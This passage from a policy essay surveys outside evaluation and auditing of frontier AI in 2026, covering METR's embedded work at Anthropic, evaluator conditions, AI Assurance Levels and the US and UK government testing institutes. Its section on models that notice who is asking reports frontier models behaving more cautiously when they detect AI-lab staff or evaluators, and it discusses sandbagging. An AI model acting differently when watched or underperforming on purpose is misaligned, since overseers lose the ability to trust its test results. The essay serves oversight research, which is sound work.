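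METR's first results from this period give both sides some support. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

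That table makes the redactions more transparent, but it doesn't let readers check METR's reasoning. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The choice of interpretation therefore matters a great deal, and the public has to take it on trust. Another evaluator also couldn't use the published version to repeat the assessment at OpenAI or Google and expect a comparable result.

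Commercial interests did shape the redactions, as Edwards had feared, but openly and for a reason Amodei had announced in advance. There is less sign so far that Anthropic suppressed criticism. The same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so it was evidently still willing to disagree with its host in public. A few weeks of work can't settle the question of cultural capture, however, because friendships and shared assumptions take longer to form.

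### The conditions evaluators ask for

Evaluators have tried to write down the terms they need. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes standards for outside evaluation, including one called AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions", one of which is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". How much access is sufficient therefore depends on the test. Evaluators may need only the public interface to study refusals, but they may need access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging.

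More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's essay. It cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that the field should standardise and enforce, and links to early uses of it by METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The letter sets five conditions for evaluators working inside a company:

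1. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Redactions should be temporary and should protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Evaluators should also be able to go straight to the company's board.
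4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and secure funding in case a company takes offence.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees doing similar work, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data. This includes private, candid conversations with staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to meeting the fifth condition, and the company has begun to meet the second. Whether it meets the third is harder to judge. Anthropic's redactions concerned intellectual property, which the letter allows, but they covered most of the key evidence, and the signatories wanted redactions to be limited in both time and scope.

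Conditions like these make an evaluation more trustworthy but don't make it comparable with others, because they leave the method to the evaluator. The second condition encourages a variety of methods, which helps catch mistakes but makes it hard to rank companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, blames a lack of technical standards for the inconsistent designs that make outside assessors' results hard to compare. Its members also want different things from an assessment.

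Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify each one. This could help readers compare verdicts across companies if several made the same claim, for instance that their monitoring covers every internal AI agent. If each company wrote its own claims, one with modest claims could pass more easily than one with ambitious claims. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of embedding evaluators that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch).

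### Staff, money and conflicts of interest

METR's team of six is small for a company like Anthropic. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because a team can't properly check work that none of its members understand. By that standard, METR's team could examine only a fraction of what Anthropic does, and other developers would need their own audit teams.

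Funding for outside evaluation is becoming less scarce. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, which would average at least $400 million a year between them. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

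The Accenture deal is a difficult case for the proposed rules on conflicts of interest. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The open letter also rules out other significant business with any frontier developer. Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, so bad news about a leading model could hurt its sales even if Anthropic never pressured it. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but readers need to know how much other business the two companies do together and who decides whether Accenture keeps the work.

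### Models that notice who is asking

All of these evaluators assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does elsewhere. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. As Krywko describes the study, the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning became longer and more critical.

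The finding matters for anyone who tests under their own name. A model that recognises a safety researcher may behave more carefully than it would with an ordinary user. Embedding could make this worse if evaluators work through staff accounts and internal tools that mark them as insiders. Recognition could also distort comparisons between evaluators, since a model might respond differently to METR than to an anonymous tester using identical prompts. A small average effect may be tolerable in a test with a wide margin for error. It is more worrying when a rare failure would be serious, because an average can hide large changes in a few cases.

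A sensible precaution is to repeat part of each test under several identities, including that of an ordinary customer, and report any difference, though this won't catch everything. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to, but newer ones no longer do so visibly, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he told Krywko.

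Chiodo suggests sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is not convinced by sampling random interactions, because that "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Records of real use can show whether a model already behaves worse outside the test, while deliberate tests can look for failures that no user has yet run into. An evaluator needs both, and only the developer can supply the records.

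Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for looking inside models because their ability to tell a test from real use increasingly undermines black-box tests, especially tests for deception. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable to humans, standardise outside evaluators' access and strengthen safeguards after release. Readable reasoning would help only if it reflected what the model was responding to, which Steinhardt says has become harder to see.

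### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never be invited to test models inside a company like Anthropic. They can test a model only after its release, through the public interface. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on the number of requests may leave the researcher with too little data for a reliable result. Testing at this stage also comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

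Independent researchers do have the advantage of choosing their own questions and having no obligations to the company, whereas an invited evaluator may hesitate to publish something that could keep it from being invited again. The signatories of the open letter recognise the value of outsiders and describe embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

Legal risk can discourage this work. A developer's terms of use may forbid what safety researchers need to do, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. The company can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Some terms prohibit benchmarking altogether, as MLCommons found with its French test. The open letter's protection against retaliation covers only evaluators whom a company has already let in, so other researchers still face these risks.

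A legal safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith. In the simplest version, a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow certain rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately first and leaving other users' data alone. The developer would also need to promise not to close their accounts, since losing access to the model would stop their research even without a lawsuit. A developer can make these promises quickly, but it can also withdraw them easily, and it would still decide who had acted in good faith. A statute would be more dependable and could apply the same rules to every company.

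The main objection is that an attacker can pose as a researcher. If someone repeatedly asks a model for help with a nerve agent, the developer can't easily tell from the prompts whether that person is testing the safeguards or trying to get past them. Registering researchers in advance would reduce the problem, but someone would again have to decide who may run tests, and a model that could recognise registered accounts might behave better for them. A workable compromise would let anyone publish ordinary tests of bias, reliability or refusals without permission, but require registration with a body other than the developer for tests that seek out dangerous instructions.

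## AI Assurance Levels: a proposal to audit whole companies

Outside evaluators negotiate their own terms with each developer, so readers have no common scale for how far to trust the results. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI working mainly on policy, and 47 co-authors proposed such a scale in their January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an outsider can be in an auditor's conclusions. Brundage and his co-authors also want auditors to examine whole companies, whereas most evaluators have looked at one model at a time.

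The paper came out with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that Brundage co-founded to promote such audits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). It does not intend to sell audits. Its donors include an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, and some current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. No donor provides most of the money, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and two other companies have offered credits for using their models. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that would carry out audits or sell insurance that relies on them, so the paper is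 partly an argument for the growth of a young industry by people who work in it.

### Why audit the company?

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and his co-authors define it, an independent auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to non-public information. Verification alone would reward vague claims, because a company that claimed only to have thought about safety could hardly fail the audit.

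The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company that developed it. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's main chatbot won't help with cyberattacks. The developer may be using a less restricted version internally, or it may give the chatbot new tools a week after the audit. A model that is safe in conversation may become dangerous when software lets it carry out a long chain of actions. And the chatbot's safeguards are useless if a thief copies the model's weights from a poorly defended server and runs them elsewhere. Brundage and his co-authors call such mistakes "abstraction errors". To avoid these errors, they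 want auditors to examine all of a company's important models, its computing hardware and its governance, including who can stop a release.

### The four levels

An AAL-1 audit offers "limited assurance" about one AI system. The auditors test several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and see the probabilities behind its answers. (Charnock and colleagues would put those probabilities in AL2, so the two scales don't match.) The auditors also read documents that the company selects and interview key staff. They might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. But they take most of the company's statements at face value, so they could miss deliberate concealment. They could also miss a gap between written policy and daily practice, or an ability that only skilled elicitation would reveal.

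At AAL-2 ("moderate assurance"), auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can see some of the model's internals, remove all its safeguards, and interview staff from several departments. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model the public uses is the one they examined. A reader of the audit could then conclude, for example, that the company reported those tests accurately and followed its own release procedure. The auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a careful, long-running fraud.

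At AAL-3, "high assurance", auditors have access to everything, including the model weights, and stay for years. They watch major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company has to pay them. They would also need to account for the company's computing power very precisely, to make sure that it hadn't trained a model in secret. If a developer's chips could do ten times the work of its largest known training run each year, and the records accounted for 95% of that capacity, the missing 5% would be enough for a secret run half that size. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but it could fail if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment, if several parties colluded, or if someone had compromised the hardware before the company bought it.

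At AAL-4, "very high assurance", auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, take chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea comes from arms control and could be used to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography they relied on.

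The authors give rough costs, which they describe as very uncertain, and dates by which each level might be practical.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with prompt investment |
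| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with prompt investment |

### What auditors can do now

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model would work against the people using it) one of the first AAL-1 audits. They also concede that such short engagements would not count as audits under some other industries' standards. Three of the co-authors work at METR, which had earlier avoided calling itself an auditor.

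AVERI planned pilot audits when it launched, but the clearest published examples since then come from METR. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR reviewed that too, then published both reviews with an appendix explaining the differences. In May, METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed after the first review.

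METR also ran a pilot that examined the risks from several developers' internal use of AI. The companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval. METR nevertheless warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

The METR team that began work inside Anthropic in October has far more access than AAL-1 requires. But the assurance level also depends on how long the auditors stay and how much they check for themselves, and METR published its first assessment only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats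 with its bioweapon filters off*.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 need methods that don't yet work at full scale. One would prove how a company used its chips without revealing its trade secrets. Another would let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing its weights or the company seeing the questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small models that no customer uses. A third is the zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it, but still takes too much computation for large models. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these and other methods.

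### How far practice falls short

*Frontier AI Auditing* compares outside assessment in January 2026 with the authors' long-term goal for it. They relied on their own experience where they found no published evidence.

| | January 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Standard public reports that justify any redactions |
| Access | Mostly the same as the public's | Similar to that of trusted engineers, in secure settings |
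| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical industries |
| Standardisation | A separate private contract each time | Clear professional norms, with incentives to follow them |
| Monitoring | One-off snapshots | Continuous, with findings downgraded when systems change |
| Scope | Mainly what the model can do | The whole company |
| Scale | A few developers, by choice | Every frontier developer |
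| Independence | Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill | Access and funding are secure whatever the findings |
| Maturity | A few specialist groups and government bodies | A full range of public and private auditors |

Access has since improved, at least at Anthropic. Standardisation has moved more slowly, and in September Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

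Providers sometimes switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are busy, or update the model halfway through a test, without telling the evaluator. These changes would undermine even a good standard, because two evaluators can believe they tested the same model when they didn't.

### Do the levels make audits comparable?

The levels make it easier to compare how much confidence two audits deserve, but not what the auditors found. One auditor might spend four months on company A's defences against hackers, while another spends four months checking whether company B's models help with biological weapons. Both could correctly report an AAL-2 audit that found no serious problems, but a reader would still not know which company is safer, because the auditors answered different questions.

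The level also doesn't indicate whether the verdict is good or bad. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Investors can compare two companies' profits because accounting standards define profit and auditors check that each company applied the definition properly. AI has a proposed scale for the auditor's work but no agreed equivalent of profit. Brundage and his co-authors accept that nobody has detailed enough criteria for auditing frontier AI. They want a standard process and report format, but they also want auditors to choose their own methods and change the scope if they find something unexpected. That freedom makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test, but it also makes results somewhat harder to compare.

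A few additions would make the levels more useful for comparing companies. Auditors could check the same core claims at every company, by the same criteria, and then investigate whatever else seemed important. They could write down their questions and pass marks before seeing any results. The paper suggests measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If they often disagreed, knowing that two companies had the same level would tell us little about how they compare.

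Auditors could also rate the quality of a developer's private tests. Brundage suggests using BenchRisk, a method for scoring benchmarks that his colleague Sean McGregor helped develop. An auditor could publish the score without disclosing the tests. Readers would then know whose testing was better, though they still couldn't compare the models' results.

### Who would ask for an audit without a law?

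Large customers, such as a bank that builds its services on a model, could insist on an audit before signing a contract so that they don't have to investigate the developer themselves. Investors could demand one before putting in billions of dollars. Kahn adds that a publicly traded developer could face lawsuits if its shares fell after an accident and it had never hired an auditor.

Insurers could have a wider effect by charging less to cover businesses that use audited models. Those businesses would then prefer such models, which would give developers a reason to pay for audits. Insurers could also require audits before covering the developers themselves. The AI Underwriting Company already writes standards for AI insurance, and Brundage told Kahn that AVERI often talks to insurers.

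Evidence from other industries is encouraging but incomplete. Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, puts its safety mark on 22 billion products a year, and companies pay for the mark partly because buyers trust it. But *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that product testing has often reached every manufacturer only when the law required it. Cyber insurance struggled until standard security assessments gave insurers enough data. Assessments helped insurers in that case, but it doesn't show that insurers can create a market for assessments. In AI, insurers could end up waiting for assessment data while assessors wait for insurers to create demand.

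There is less evidence from AI itself. Some insurers now offer AI cover, but others are moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and an insurer that won't pay for such harm has little reason to ask for an audit. The authors therefore want governments to decide quickly what insurers may exclude. They also expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing more powerful models.

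### The case for compulsory audits

The main argument for legally requiring audits is that the developers who most need one may be the least likely to buy one. A company that cuts corners can undercut rivals that pay for audits. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, give selling products low priority, so customers have little influence over them. A serious accident could also harm people who never bought the product or invested in the company, and so had no chance to demand an audit.

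Waiting for the market can also do harm. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation industry leaders supported federal rules in 1926 because they thought people wouldn't fly in large numbers unless flying became safer.

A badly timed law could still do harm. If it required more audits than qualified auditors could carry out, firms might rush through them. The cost could also keep small companies from launching products. Auditors would have little to enforce, because existing rules generally require developers to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. Brundage and his co-authors see government purchasing as a middle course. Officials could require an audit before buying AI for hospitals or the armed forces, though this wouldn't affect developers that don't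 sell to governments. The paper discusses a general mandate but doesn't recommend a particular design.

Compulsory checks also need independent checkers. American law required certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but the regulator had delegated so much of the work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. The authors propose a body to inspect and accredit AI auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Enron had paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the auditor a strong reason to keep its client happy. The authors hope for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying AI auditors that avoid this problem, but don't choose one.

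### How many auditors would it take?

A rough estimate shows the scale of the work. Suppose there are ten frontier developers, each has two audits a year, and each audit takes eight people three months:

10 developers × 2 audits × 8 auditors × ¼ year = 40 person-years a year

In early 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that probably a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. If there were 300, the audits would take about 13% of their time. But that workforce includes more than 100 technical staff at AISI, who work for the British government. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, or 36 to 70 in total. If those two organizations did all the audits, the work would take more than half of their combined time and possibly all of it.

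Auditors also need time to develop tests, train and write up what they have learned. If they spent 60% of their time on audits, the audits would require about 67 people. Keeping eight auditors at each company all year, as AAL-3 might require, would take 80 person-years of auditing alone. Auditors also aren't interchangeable, since an expert in biological weapons can't inspect a data centre's security.

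Money looks like the smaller problem. AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, one of these audits would cost about $930,000, close to the paper's estimate for AAL-2. All twenty would cost under $19 million, a small fraction of what Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend each year on embedded evaluation.

Qualified people are harder to find, and the companies they would audit can often pay them more. Brundage told Kahn that auditors could form "dream teams" from accounting firms, security companies, safety non-profits and universities. According to the paper, the existing workforce and new recruits could probably cover the lower levels for every developer, but not the highest ones. The paper describes academics and graduate students as a promising source of recruits, though many may later want jobs at the companies they audited.

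## Government testing institutes in the United States and Britain

Governments can also employ the testers themselves. Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. Eleven jurisdictions now have such a body, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy website. AISI and CAISI both test models before release, but unlike ordinary regulators, they cannot order a company to hand over a model.

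### What the two institutes have to work with

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The original agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

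On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or no safeguards, so it can measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals, which AILuminate cannot do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

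The commerce secretary assigned CAISI its role, and a later secretary could take it away because no statute defines it. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law. Other bills would have the centre license private auditors. AISI has no statutory mandate either, so it also depends on developers' consent.

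The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than five times as much funding as its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI lists £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, part of it a loan from a government technology fund.

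IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, slightly more than the lower of IFP's two estimates.

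By a rough calculation, $15 million would pay for about 32 people and their computing if CAISI spent as much per person as AVERI plans to, about $464,000 a year. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubt that CAISI has the resources for a long review of every model, and note that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, two new models would arrive each month. If each review took 30 days, CAISI would be reviewing two models at any time, with 16 people for each. If each took 90 days, it would be reviewing six models at a time, with about five people for each and nobody left to write standards.

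### How a test's budget can decide the verdict

In AISI's cyber research, the best models' time horizon rose from about two hours to about 14 hours when the token cap was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. A government that used such figures to decide whether a model is dangerous could easily be wrong.

The higher cap allows 20 times as many tokens, which is about 4.3 doublings. If the time horizon grew at a steady rate between the two caps, each doubling of the cap lengthened it by about 57%, since 1.57^4.3 is roughly 7.

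If a government restricted any model with a horizon of more than eight hours, the result would depend on the token cap used in testing. On these figures, the same model would score about 6.4 hours with a cap of 15 million tokens and about 8.9 hours with a cap of 25 million, so it would be restricted only under the larger cap. A legal threshold therefore has to specify the token budget as well as the score. AISI drew a similar lesson in July. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

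Developers can read and dispute AISI's research. CAISI also used to share information about the models it tested, but in June its public reporting became a political issue.

### From a voluntary order to withdrawn models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find severe security flaws in every major web browser and operating system. The White House responded by drafting an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. In May it invited the heads of the leading developers to a signing ceremony, then cancelled the event about three hours beforehand. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning to pass on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. Days earlier, by contrast, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from the president's movement had asked him to make testing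 compulsory.

President Trump signed a version of the order on June 2. The full text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up two procedures. The first is a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The second is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

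The government has access for up to 30 days before the model goes to those partners. General release comes after that, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

CAISI has a small role in this arrangement. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work and consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST. The order provided no new funding. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

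That month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about the reports.

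By then the Commerce Department had acted against a developer, applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice Americans lost access too, as Adam Conner recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's approach "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", but accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases.

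Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, twelve days after the preview, the administration was reported to have approved a broad launch.

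### A rulebook the public cannot read

The White House finished the framework at the start of August. An official told Reuters that it included voluntary tests of the most advanced American models' hacking abilities, but did not immediately say what metrics the tests would use or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On August 4, officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, and the government decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

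Secrecy may weaken even a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry in the industry that companies outside the meeting might stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. The secrecy was defended on the grounds that national security required it and that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

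MLCommons hides AILuminate's official prompts but publishes its hazard categories, grades and thresholds, so developers know what the test is for without knowing the questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a similar approach for the American framework, in which the NSA could keep its test questions secret while the government published the level of computing power or ability that triggers a review. Export rules for computer hardware already work this way, with public limits on measures such as processor speed.

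Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the Trump administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

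The government did have to supply an index of the records it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government offered as the record of its legal authority. The other 28, totalling 46 pages, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The government argued that publication could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

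The earliest message in the index is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving early customers before they had finished the rules for doing so. The index doesn't show whether any company objected, and a developer worried about misuse might have welcomed the government's help in choosing whom to trust.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

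In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In a longer piece for the Center for American Progress, a think tank generally critical of the Trump administration, he argues that the government now does for frontier models what a licensing authority does: it decides what standard a product must meet, who may have it and when it may go on sale. In his account, the export controls showed developers what might happen if they displeased officials, OpenAI limited its launch two weeks later, and the approval in July was the last step. He writes, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one."

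Some on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the order had really created an involuntary system of pre-release approval.

The government says the framework is voluntary, and the wording of the order supports this. Just Security, a legal publication, adds that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and expects that courts would quickly block one. A developer that refused a request under the framework might therefore win in court. But OpenAI waited only twelve days for its broad launch, and few companies would go to court against the government to avoid such a short wait.

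Conner's case is weaker where it depends on motive. He writes that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests, but he doesn't identify a request that Anthropic refused under the framework. The framework did not exist when the Commerce Department acted. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since February over military use of the company's models, which could also explain the department's action. Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

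His argument about the effect on developers is stronger. After June, a company had good reason to think that it needed the government's approval before a major release, whatever the order said. Developers currently have much of the burden of a licensing system without the published criteria, deadline and way to appeal that an ordinary one would give them.

Conner wants Congress to replace this with a limited legal power. A president could temporarily restrict a model but would have to disclose the decision and defend it in court, and Congress could overrule it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a related argument in May, when the order seemed dead. They argued that a formal voluntary process, despite its faults, was better than officials getting access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case.

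### What a government tester gains and loses

A government's intelligence agencies know things that no private evaluator does, including which attacks foreign states have attempted and which defences failed, so they can build tests around real threats. They can also handle weapons questions too sensitive for MLCommons to send to a developer's servers. A public institute takes no fee from the company it tests, so it need not worry, as a commercial auditor might, about losing the next contract over a harsh report.

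A government testing institute has a reason to avoid embarrassing a developer that can withdraw from its access agreement, even though taxpayers pay the institute's staff. Invited evaluators such as METR face the same pressure. The government could relieve it by making access compulsory, as the European Union has done for its own testers.

Political direction is a separate problem. NIST's budget plan gives CAISI the job of promoting the "marketplace dominance" of American AI over foreign competitors. A foreign customer would have reason to wonder how staff with that goal chose the tasks and which results they published, even though the tests themselves may be honest. The pause in CAISI's reports also shows that officials elsewhere in government can decide what the public sees, whatever the testers prefer.

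Secrecy makes it harder to detect bias. Conner imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting a rival's through, perhaps one in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that this has happened. If it did, outsiders would need the criteria and results for both models to prove it, but the government treats even the framework as secret.

Britain's institute has more freedom to publish, but it relies on companies mostly based abroad. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner under the American framework. Conner was still asking in October whether the framework ruled out sharing models with other governments. A ban on foreign users like the one in June could also shut out British testers unless officials made an exception. AISI might then lose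 access to a model without either it or the developer having chosen that.

### Getting several institutes to test alike

Institutes can make their results more comparable by agreeing on methods. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks and the International Network's advice to evaluators are voluntary attempts to do this. NIST can also supply the test itself. In July it launched a platform that will grade models in selected areas with exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Keeping the data exclusive should limit contamination.

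Testers can interpret written guidance differently, so institutes also run tests jointly. Korea and Singapore recently finished a joint test of whether AI agents leak data. Joint tests can help distinguish differences in results caused by the models from those caused by the testers.

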